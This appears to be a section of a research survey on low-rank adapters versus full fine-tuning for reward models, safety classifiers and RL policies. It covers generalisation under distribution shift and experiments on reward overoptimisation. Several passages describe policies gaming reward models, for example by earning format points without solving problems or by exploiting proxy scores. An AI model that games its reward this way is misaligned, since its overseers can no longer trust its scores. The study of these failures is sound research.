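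### Other reward models

Few recent papers on reward models compare ranks or training methods, and those that do tend to be small. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) has the clearest rank sweep. The researchers trained a text-embedding model on 750 examples with the same kind of loss as a reward model, and averaged its accuracy over 11 datasets:

| Rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
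| Accuracy (%) | 67.6 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 63.8 |

They attribute the fall at high ranks to having too few examples to constrain the extra parameters, which then overwrite useful structure from pretraining. This agrees with the theory that a lower rank generalises better when labels are scarce. But they used one seed, and they trained every rank with the settings they had selected for their main model. They also set α to three times the rank, so a higher-rank adapter makes larger changes at the same learning rate. The rank-64 adapter might have done better with smaller steps.

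*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) tested DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of each weight vector separately, on very small models with 150 and 400 million parameters. Combining DoRA with freezing the lower layers improved accuracy in some domains, and DoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning on reasoning. This is another reason to doubt that adapters suit only large models.

Freezing part of a model can also lower accuracy on familiar data. In *GRAM* (2025), freezing part of an 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points on test data like its training data, but raised its RewardBench score by 2.6.

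Some researchers choose a high rank and assume that the adapter's limits then don't matter. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses rank 256 for both the reward model and the policy, and the researchers expect this to represent full fine-tuning well. The choice is reasonable, but they did not test that expectation, and they support it partly with measurements of intrinsic dimension, which are weak evidence about rank.

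No published study appears to compare adapters with full fine-tuning on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models to accompany the benchmark. They varied the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, but not adapter rank.

### What average accuracy hides

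Pairwise accuracy weights every pair in the test set equally, so common and easy pairs dominate it. If 60% of pairs have an obvious answer and 40% are subtle, a reward model that gets 95% of the obvious pairs right and guesses on the subtle ones scores 77%. A model that gets 85% of the obvious pairs and 65% of the subtle ones right also scores 77%. Only the second model has learned anything about subtle harms, but both scores would fit among those in the harmlessness column of the Google table.

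Reward models with nearly the same overall accuracy can differ in accuracy on particular kinds of prompt. On most RewardBench 2 prompts, a model must pick the one good response out of four, and its overall score is the average over six domains. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, INF-ORM and one by Malik and colleagues, score 76.5% and 76.1% overall. They have the same scores on maths and on following precise instructions, but on safety prompts INF-ORM is wrong 3.6% of the time and the other model 11.6%.

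Preference data can also contain few examples of the judgements that matter most. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined test pairs from two safety datasets, including the harmlessness data from the Google study. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as avoiding harm or being helpful. The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs, and in the rest they agreed or had no bearing on the choice. A reward model can therefore score well on average without learning how the annotators weigh conflicting principles.

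The labels also limit what accuracy can show. Where the principles agreed on the better response, the human annotators of the harmlessness data still chose the other one 29% of the time. The reward models that Buyl and colleagues tested on these data did so only 21–23% of the time. GPT-4o, which applied the principles, may have misjudged some of these pairs. But if it was mostly right, a reward model could gain accuracy by imitating the annotators' mistakes, and a 2-point lead on harmlessness would not necessarily mean better judgement.

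Overall accuracy barely reflects errors on rare preferences. If 1% of pairs concern one kind of request, and a reward model's accuracy on them falls from 90% to 10%, its overall accuracy drops by only 0.8 points. A study that can only detect differences of 4.5 points or more would miss the same collapse even if it affected 5% of pairs. These are also the errors that a rank limit is most likely to cause, because a low-rank adapter can leave out directions that only rare requests depend on.

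Even on common requests, a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, as long as they suited the policy. When the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, results often got much worse, even with a high benchmark score. A loss of 1 or 2 points of accuracy from using an adapter would therefore probably not show up in the policy's average scores. A reward model's failure on a rare kind of request might not show up either, because averages can hide rare failures.

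## Reward models and safety classifiers under distribution shift

A rank limit could help or hurt a reward model on inputs unlike its training data. An adapter might preserve general features from pretraining that might still work in a new setting. But it might be too weak to learn the distinction behind the labels, and instead learn a shortcut that usually agrees with them. There is little direct evidence on reward models. Most studies compare adapters with methods that change even less of the model, and the most careful comparison with full fine-tuning used small classifiers of unsafe prompts.

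### How training can distort pretrained features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning of image classifiers with training only a new head on frozen features. On average across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was more accurate than head-only training on images from the training distribution (85% vs. 83%) but less accurate on images from outside it (59% vs. 66%).

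They explain the loss with a two-layer linear network. A matrix F turns an input x into features, and a head v turns those features into a prediction, vᵀFx. With squared error, the gradient for F is

−2 v eᵀX

where the rows of X are the training inputs and e lists the prediction errors. If a new input u is at right angles to every training input, then Xu = 0 and the gradient step leaves its features unchanged. Training therefore moves the features of familiar inputs but not those of u. The head changes at the same time, and it ends up suited only to the features that moved.

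Suppose each input has two coordinates, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and the right answer is 4x₁ + 4x₂. In all the training inputs, x₂ is zero. If the feature is frozen, training sets the head to 4 and the model is right on every input. If the feature is trained too, and the head starts at zero, training in small steps ends with the feature 2.13x₁ + x₂ and a head of 1.88. The model is still right about x₁, because 2.13 × 1.88 ≈ 4, but it gives x₂ a weight of 1.88 instead of 4.

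Stopping early does not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues found that, when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large, full fine-tuning never matched frozen features on unfamiliar data during training. Training the head first with everything else frozen, then fine-tuning the whole model, beat ordinary full fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Reward models usually start with a random head, so fine-tuning could distort their features in the same way, and training the head first would take little extra compute.

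The argument depends on good pretrained features. When the pretrained model was weaker, or the test images were very close to the training images, full fine-tuning did better than frozen features on the unfamiliar data as well.

The gradient above is a column multiplied by a row, so each step has rank 1. Distorting the features therefore takes very few directions, and a low-rank adapter with a high learning rate could distort them more than gentle full fine-tuning. This means the theory does not support placing adapters halfway between frozen features and full fine-tuning. Adapters usually forget less from pretraining, but in the experiments by Shuttleworth and colleagues they forgot more at the highest learning rates.

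### When a low rank favours a shortcut

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) models an adapter's update as a sum of contributions from the training examples. It assumes that each contribution has one part that serves the task and another that serves a spurious shortcut, such as a tone of voice that happens to go with the right answers. This assumption helps show when a low rank would favour the shortcut.

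Suppose each of 1,000 training examples moves the weights one unit along the same shortcut direction and one unit along one of ten task directions, depending on the subject of the prompt. If the directions are all perpendicular and the subjects are equally common, the full update has a singular value of 1,000 for the shortcut and 100 for each task direction. The best rank-1 approximation keeps only the shortcut. An adapter needs rank 11 to represent the full update.

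The result reverses if the task uses one shared direction and the examples contain ten different shortcuts, because a rank-1 adapter would keep the task and drop the shortcuts. A preference for long answers could plausibly take up a single direction, but so could a general representation of harmfulness. Theory alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a rank limit will favor the task or the shortcuts in a reward model.

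### Reward models that keep their ability to write

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, applied the feature-distortion argument to reward models. They kept the language model's original next-word layer next to the new reward head and trained both on the same internal vectors:

total loss = 0.99 × preference loss + 0.01 × text-generation loss

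In the recommended version, the text-generation loss falls as the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. This helps keep the internal vectors useful for generating text while the reward head learns to score it.

They compared this regularised model with an ordinary reward model and with a head trained on frozen features, all starting from Gemma 2B, a small open model. The familiar test data came from the same collection as the training comparisons. The unfamiliar data were HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. These are the accuracies, in percent:

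| Training comparisons | Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen features | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Regularised | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Regularised | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
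| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Regularised | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

When trained on 8,000 comparisons, the ordinary model scores 3.9 points higher than the frozen-feature model on familiar data and 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment, roughly as the distortion argument implies. This is weak evidence, because HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so a score near 67% has a standard error of about 3 points. With more training data, the ordinary model scores higher on all three tests. The frozen-feature model hardly improves between 8,000 and 400,000 comparisons, so it seems to be limited by its features rather than by the amount of data.

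According to the paper's appendices, all the Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B reward models that were not frozen, including the ordinary ones, used rank-32 adapters. Yang and colleagues fully fine-tuned only one model, a regularised one based on Llama 3 8B. It scored 87.0% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for another team's model built from the same starting point and data. They trained no adapter version of it, so none of their results, including those in the table, compare adapters with full fine-tuning.

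The table does help show whether rank 32 was too low for good generalisation. The ordinary and regularised models had adapters of the same rank. A rank-32 adapter could therefore represent a reward model that scores 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, but ordinary training on the same comparisons produced one that scores 73.4%. The regularised models in the table also had a slightly larger head, which could account for some of the difference. But a regularised Mistral 7B with an ordinary linear head scored 78.3% on RewardBench after 40,000 comparisons, while the unregularised one scored 68.2%. The training objective limited the ordinary models more than the rank did.

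Yang and colleagues also tested how the reward models held up when something selected for high scores. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They raised n from 1 to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to

log n − (n − 1)/n ≈ 5

and judged the chosen responses with a larger-scale "gold" reward model trained on the whole preference collection. Past a divergence of 4, or about 150 responses, the gold score levelled off or fell for some of the ordinary models, even though their own scores kept rising. The regularised models' gold scores continued to rise. With reward models based on Mistral 7B, the regularised one reached a gold score of about 1.5 and the ordinary one only 0.5.

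The difference was clearer with PPO, run without a KL penalty. The gold scores of policies trained against ordinary reward models began to fall early. GPT-4o, another AI judge, compared the final policies on 100 prompts. The policy trained against the regularised model won 68% of comparisons with Gemma 2B reward models and 73% with Mistral 7B, while the ordinary policy won 27% and 21%. The rest were ties. Since the reward models used adapters of equal rank, rank cannot explain why the ordinary ones were easier to exploit.

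### Adapters and frozen directions

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models on a much wider range of shifts. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets and used LLaMA-30B, an older open model, with an adapter. In one of the stronger results, a reward model trained only on Python problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

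Other test sets targeted particular failures. One contained instructions that offered a reward for disobeying them, such as $100 for writing in capitals after being told not to. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher. Clymer and colleagues found that the adapter-trained models tended to favour text to which the original language model assigned high probability. In 70% of test comparisons, they chose the same response as a baseline that always picks the more probable one, while they chose the correct response in only 66%.

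For the 15 hardest pairs, they compared the adapter with several methods that change less. One of these, mass mean shift, finds a single direction in the model's frozen internal vectors that separates good responses from bad ones. Clymer and colleagues measured generalisation as

(S − Z) / T

where S is accuracy on the test set after training on the other set, Z is the accuracy of the more-probable-response baseline, and T is the best accuracy that any method reached by training on the right kind of data.

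| Method | Accuracy when trained and tested on the same kind of data | Generalisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 86% | 12% |
| Adapter | 94% | 4% |
| Prompt tuning | 84% | −1% |

The highest possible generalisation score here is about 48%. The adapter fits each kind of data best but generalises less well than a single frozen direction, which supports the idea that changing the model less can help. However, prompt tuning did worst of the three, even though it changes none of the model's weights and only adds trainable vectors to the input, so how much a method can change is evidently a poor guide to what it will learn. Even mass mean shift scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 test sets.

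The 94% figure also suggests that limited capacity did not cause the adapter's failures. With the right training data, an adapter could represent the right judgement for each test set. The failing adapter went wrong because its training data also fitted another rule.

No one seems to have published the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train reward models at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, then test them all under distribution shift. Clymer and colleagues come closest, but their comparison has no fully fine-tuned model. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) varies the rank for a related problem, in which Mistral 7B learns to reject any request outside a permitted area. With direct preference optimisation, higher ranks tended to work better, and clearly did on one of the three tasks. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which pushes the internal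 vectors for unwanted requests away from their original directions. Methods based on it worked best below the highest rank. On one task, when they combined circuit breaking with supervised fine-tuning, rank made little difference on familiar requests, but the middle ranks did best on unfamiliar ones. A team that chooses a reward model's rank by its accuracy on familiar data could miss an effect like this.

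### A controlled comparison with safety classifiers

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* includes full fine-tuning. The study trained two 400-million-parameter models to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right and can write text. Both had the same number of layers and were pretrained on the same text. The rank-16 adapters had 8.1 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the full model.

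The researchers trained on 29,095 human-labeled prompts, and the familiar test set had 1,709 more. They trained most versions with 15 random seeds and report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe ones. On the decoder, full fine-tuning beat the adapter by about 2.7 points at the preset learning rates. The encoder's gap was slightly smaller and disappeared with tuning. The researchers did not run the same search for the decoder, but halving the adapter's learning rate raised one decoder version's score by 1.7 points.

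They used three unfamiliar sources of prompts. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many of which disguise a harmful request. ToxicChat contains real messages from users. OR-Bench consists mostly of harmless prompts that look harmful, with a smaller set of harmful ones as a check. The first three columns of results show balanced accuracy, and the last two show the share of prompts that the classifier flagged as unsafe, all in percent:

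| Model and output | Training | Familiar | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless | OR-Bench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new head | Adapter | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
| Encoder, new head | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Decoder, new head | Adapter | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder, new head | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
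| Decoder, written verdict | Adapter | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| Decoder, written verdict | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Adapter | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |

When the training data did not include a reason, full fine-tuning did better than adapters on WildJailbreak and ToxicChat in all three comparisons. The largest gap was 5.8 points, for the encoder on WildJailbreak, which is more than five standard errors with 15 seeds per method. Taken alone, this would be good evidence that adapters generalise worse.

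But these scores all come from the preset learning rates, and the researchers report no scores on unfamiliar data for the tuned encoders. Each method's preset rate was four times the one they later selected for it, and this hurt the adapter much more. One likely reason is that they multiplied the adapter's update by α/√r, which was 16, instead of the usual α/r, which would have been 4. An adapter that trains too fast may also damage its pretrained features, so the gap on WildJailbreak might shrink or disappear with a tuned learning rate, as the gap on familiar data did.

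Some of the OR-Bench difference comes from the classifiers' different decision thresholds. The fully fine-tuned decoder with a new head flags 8 points fewer of the harmless prompts than its adapter counterpart, but also 6 points fewer of the harmful ones. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. On OR-Bench, the two decoders with new heads have nearly equal ROC-AUC, at 0.66 with full fine-tuning and 0.65 with the adapter. The encoders differ more, at 0.92 and 0.87.

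Another test put the familiar prompts in capital letters. Full fine-tuning's lead grew from 2 points to 6 on the encoder, but on the decoder with a new head, full fine-tuning went from 3 points ahead to 3 points behind. A shift that doesn't change the prompts' meaning can therefore reverse which method does better.

All the trained classifiers generalised poorly compared with Ministral 3 8B, a chat model that the researchers instructed but did not train for the task. When it wrote a verdict, Ministral scored 76.8% on familiar prompts, below every trained classifier, but 77.7% on WildJailbreak. It flagged 2.6% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and caught 94.7% of the harmful ones. This fits the idea that training on a narrow dataset damages general features, but Ministral is about twenty times larger and comes from a different model family, which could also explain the gap.

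### Training the model to give a reason

In the last two rows of the table, the decoder learned to write a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. Ministral wrote the reasons for the training data after seeing the human labels. At test time the decoder writes the verdict first, so the reason cannot influence it, and any benefit from the reasons must come through training.

Adding reasons to the labels raised the low-rank adapter's accuracy on familiar prompts by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning's by only 1.3, which closed the gap. The researchers had expected this task to be harder for the adapter, because it has to fit a whole sentence as well as a label. If rank 16 had been too small to learn the labels, adding more to learn should have lowered accuracy. The 4.0 points may overstate the benefit, because the version without reasons did better at half the learning rate and the researchers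 did not retrain the version with reasons at that rate.

The improvement on unfamiliar prompts was much larger. On WildJailbreak, the adapter gained 13 points and full fine-tuning gained 11. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts that the adapter flagged fell from 66% to 29%, and the adapter caught more of the harmful ones.

These rows are the fairest available test of generalisation, because the adapter and full fine-tuning perform equally well on familiar data. On WildJailbreak, the adapter scores 69.0% and full fine-tuning 68.7%. With nine seeds each, that difference is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. The differences on the other unfamiliar sets are also within the noise. Rank-16 adapters therefore showed no clear disadvantage under distribution shift when they had learned the familiar task as well as full fine-tuning did.

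To find out why reasons help, the researchers replaced them with other text in the adapter's training data. A fixed sentence of similar length gave no benefit. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain on familiar data, and reasons taken from any prompt kept 42%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on reasons fitting their prompts. Reasons may help by making shortcuts less useful, since a model can guess a label from an alarming word but needs to take in more of the request to explain what is wrong with it.

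Training data from the new setting can have an even larger effect. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries. After the model trained on summaries of Reddit posts, an AI judge preferred its news summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time. Training on news summaries written by a larger model raised this to 83% but made the model's writing less varied. These models are policies rather than reward models, but the 47-point difference is more than twice the largest gap between adapters and full fine-tuning in the classifier study.

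### From safety classifiers to reward models

A safety classifier with a new head is built much like a reward model. Both turn an internal vector into a score and learn from labels that carry at most one bit each. ROC-AUC also has the same form as pairwise accuracy.

ROC-AUC for a safety classifier compares safe prompts with unsafe ones. These are usually about unrelated subjects, so the classifier can often tell them apart by topic, for instance by giving a high score to anything about weapons. A reward model compares two responses to the same prompt, so topic helps much less and other shortcuts, such as length, matter more. An adapter that avoids one kind of shortcut may still learn the other.

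The kind of shift also affects which reward model is more accurate. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared ordinary reward models with "implicit" ones, which have no reward head and use the probability that a language model assigns to a response. They trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same preferences. The ordinary models were more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, because the implicit models relied more on particular words. On maths and code, the implicit models did as well or better. Likewise, if adapters and full fine-tuning are ranked by how well they handle disguised requests, that ranking might not hold for a new language or subject.

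The classifier study's most useful lesson for reward models is that results on unfamiliar prompts can vary widely between seeds. For every trained classifier, accuracy on familiar prompts had a standard deviation of at most 2 points across seeds, but the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged had a standard deviation of between 9 and 20 points. At a standard deviation of 15, a comparison with one run per method could reliably detect only a difference of about 60 points, and even 15 runs per method could reliably detect only a difference of about 15. Reward models may vary less, but if a study trains only one at each rank and tests it on unfamiliar data, variation between seeds could easily look like an effect of rank.

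Classifier tests also use a fixed set of prompts. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training has to generalise well in the worst case, because the policy may learn to exploit its weak points.

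## Experiments on reward hacking

Training tends to lead a policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Limiting the reward model's rank changes which mistakes it makes. Several researchers have suggested that these mistakes might be harder to exploit when the policy's rank is limited, because low-rank policies seem to stay closer to their starting point.

### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, because human ratings of every checkpoint would cost too much. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score plays no part in this optimisation, so it can show when optimising against the proxy makes responses worse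 by the gold model's standard. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. With the starting policy's average gold score as zero, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed these curves:

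R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score under reinforcement learning rises by 1.36 to a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1) ≈ 2.7, which is a divergence of d² ≈ 7.4. By a divergence of 55, the whole gain has disappeared. If β were 0.4, the peak would come at a divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.8. In the reinforcement learning runs, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, so the advantage of larger reward models appears as a lower β.

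Larger policies did not overoptimise more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Size and rank restrict a policy in different ways, but this result counts against the idea that a more restricted policy hacks less.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early, although they warn that this may be sensitive to the training settings. An adapter that only slowed this divergence would also act like early stopping. To show that a low rank protects against reward hacking, an experiment would have to find a higher gold score at the same divergence or at the same proxy score. Checking both would be better, because divergence is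 a poor way to compare different training methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, and a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially at a low divergence.

### Adapters in the reward model

One defence against overoptimisation is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Training them as adapters on one shared frozen model takes less memory than fully fine-tuning each one. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that such adapters tend to be too similar. They start from the same weights and learn from the same comparisons, so their disagreement is a poor guide to which scores are unreliable.

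To make the adapters differ, they added a term to the training objective. They stack the five adapters' A matrices, which set the input directions that each adapter responds to, into one tall matrix and reward a high value of

(sum of its singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares)

If two rank-1 adapters both have A = (1, 0), the stacked matrix has a single nonzero singular value, √2, and the ratio is 1. If one of them has A = (0, 1) instead, the singular values are 1 and 1, and the ratio rises to 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. The denominator prevents training from raising the ratio just by making the weights larger. The term affects only A, so two adapters could respond to different directions and still produce the same score as each other for every response.

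During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward is the average of the five scores minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Zhai and colleagues also subtract a running average from the standard deviation, which does not change the ranking of responses. Suppose all five adapters give a plain answer a 2, while a strange answer gets 0, 0, 0, 5 and 10. The strange answer has the higher average, 3, but its standard deviation is 4. With a multiple of 1, its reward is therefore −1, compared with 2 for the plain answer.

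In the main test, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy learned to summarise Reddit posts. The reward models had 350 million parameters and were trained on data labelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. When the policy trained on the plain average of the five scores, it overoptimised significantly, even though the adapters were diverse. Adding the disagreement penalty to the reward eliminated the overoptimisation across four seeds. The final average proxy score was lower than without the penalty, and the final gold score was higher.

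The run without the penalty shows that a policy can exploit low-rank reward models even when it is optimised against the average score of five of them. It doesn't show whether they are easier to exploit than fully fine-tuned ones. Zhai and colleagues' full method gave higher gold scores than a single fully fine-tuned reward model on summaries and on a question-answering task, but the two setups differed in training method, number of reward models and penalty. No published experiment appears to train one adapter-based and one fully fine-tuned reward model on the same labels and then optimise a policy against each.

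Disagreement between ensemble members also cannot reveal a mistake they all make. If the training comparisons favour long answers, five adapters on the same frozen model will probably all score long answers too highly, and the penalty for disagreement will be small. Yang and colleagues showed with their regularised reward models that changing the training objective can make a reward model harder to exploit without changing its rank.

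Some evidence from outside language models suggests that a rank limit can itself improve a model that scores actions. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied low-rank updates to critics, networks that predict future reward and guide a policy much as a reward model does. On four tasks, critics with a rank limit from the start did about as well as, and often better than, critics that trained without one for the first quarter or half of the run. The researchers think the limit keeps the critic from fitting noise. However, a critic learns partly from its own changing predictions, a source of noise that a reward model trained on fixed human labels lacks.

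### Adapters in the policy

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) made the best-known case that an adapter can replace the KL penalty. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO and rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices. AI judges compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 37.0% of comparisons. A public model that another team had fully fine-tuned with a KL penalty won 46.7%. The adapter policy won 47.5% with the same penalty and 48.2% with none.

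The 1.5-point lead over full fine-tuning is too small to mean much, since a win rate on 805 instructions has a sampling error of nearly 2 points. The adapter policies also trained for 100 steps, while the public model trained for the equivalent of 40. Most importantly, Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning without a penalty, a test they say their idea needs. Full fine-tuning might have done just as well without the penalty.

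Their other measurements show that using rank-8 adapters did not keep the policy close to its starting point. After 180 steps, the divergence was about six times as high without the penalty as with the standard penalty. Across checkpoints from many runs, all with rank-8 adapters, the win rate followed the overoptimisation pattern: it rose steeply with divergence, peaked at a divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 per token, and then fell.

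Sun and colleagues also asked some of the models to write biographies of 183 people and checked each factual claim:

| Policy | Claims that were correct | Claims per biography | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| Rank 8, KL penalty | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
| Rank 8, no penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

The adapter policy without a penalty provides better evidence for a protective effect. It wrote almost as much as the fully fine-tuned policy, and a larger share of its claims were true. Both averaged about 13 correct claims per biography, but the adapter policy made about 21 false ones and the fully fine-tuned policy about 24. However, the fully fine-tuned policy is a single public model with its own training settings, which could explain the difference.

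In the workshop paper *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of the comparison that Sun and colleagues could not. They trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the GSM8K maths problems, with ranks from 4 to 128. Divergence grew with rank in all three models and was about ten times higher at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy barely changed, so the extra divergence did no visible harm. Without a penalty, Qwen2.5-3B scored 76.0% on GSM8K at rank 4 and 77.6% at rank 128.

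One experiment compared rank 16 with full fine-tuning on the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B. With or without a KL penalty, the rank-16 runs stayed at least ten times closer to the starting policy and finished with a reward just under 4. With full fine-tuning, the reward was 3 with the penalty and fell to zero without it.

This difference isn't reward hacking, because a policy that hacks its reward earns a high one and the fully fine-tuned policy earned none. The adapter seems to have prevented training from breaking down, which may have happened in full fine-tuning because the steps were too large. Rottman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005 throughout, although full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate than adapters do. A fully fine-tuned run at a lower rate might have remained stable without a penalty. They also used only one seed and 300 steps, and describe the results as preliminary.

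Their theory does not settle the matter either. For a network with one layer, they derive an upper limit on the divergence that grows with

(2√r + √m + √n)²

where r is the rank and m and n are the dimensions of the weight matrix. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, raising the rank from 4 to 128 increases this expression by only 30%, because the size of the matrix dominates it. The limit depends exponentially on the expression, so it can grow faster than that, but a higher upper limit does not mean that the policy will actually drift further. The proof also assumes that both adapter matrices start with random values, whereas B normally starts at zero.

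### The collapse at rank 128

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, reported the most dramatic effect of rank on a policy. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems by reinforcement learning, without any supervised fine-tuning first. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, then dropped to 4.7% at rank 128. They repeated part of the sweep with larger batches. Each run made one pass through the data, so a larger batch meant fewer training steps:

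| Rank | Batch of 64 (674 steps) | Batch of 128 (337 steps) | Batch of 256 (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

An earlier abstract of *Structure Over Scale* attributes the collapse to "degenerate solutions" that satisfy the reward without coherent reasoning. If this were right, it would be strong evidence that a low rank prevents reward hacking. The reward did make such a solution possible. A correct answer earned 1 point, but a response could also earn up to 0.75 points for its format, by closing its reasoning section properly and writing something after it. A policy that learned only the format could therefore earn 0.75 of the 1.75 available points without solving any problems.

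Kazakov and Javat describe the collapse differently in the full paper. They report that the high-rank adapters trained with a batch size of 256 stayed near zero accuracy throughout, and conclude that these runs never started to learn the task. But accuracy could also stay near zero if the policy settled on the format points early, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases. The format score would help, because it should be high if the policy hacked the reward and low if it learned nothing.

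Full fine-tuning can represent anything that a rank-128 adapter can, yet it scored 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5% with three seeds, so freedom to find bad solutions cannot fully explain why the rank-128 and rank-256 runs collapsed. The LoRA variant DoRA scored 75.0% at rank 64 and did not collapse at any rank tested, but the highest was 64. The number of directions that the update actually used doesn't explain the collapse either. By a measure similar to stable rank, the successful rank-64 run used about 14 directions, the failed rank-128 run about 10 and the failed rank-256 run about 18.

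Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a second seed gave nearly the same results for ranks 64 and 256. Poor tuning is more plausible, because every rank had the same learning rate, α and single pass through the data. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse. Too few steps clearly hurt some runs. For example, the rank-8 adapter with a batch size of 256 was still improving when its run ended. But the number of steps cannot be the only cause, because rank 128 failed with the same 674 steps that were enough for rank 64.

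The collapse did not occur in other sweeps. Kazakov and Javat note that Thinking Machines trained the same base model at rank 128 without one, and the accuracy of Rottman and colleagues' three models was stable up to rank 128. Those three had already been trained to follow instructions, which makes reinforcement learning easier to start. The collapse therefore seems specific to one training recipe. That recipe was also sensitive to the learning rate schedule, since every method failed when the rate stayed constant instead of falling during the run.

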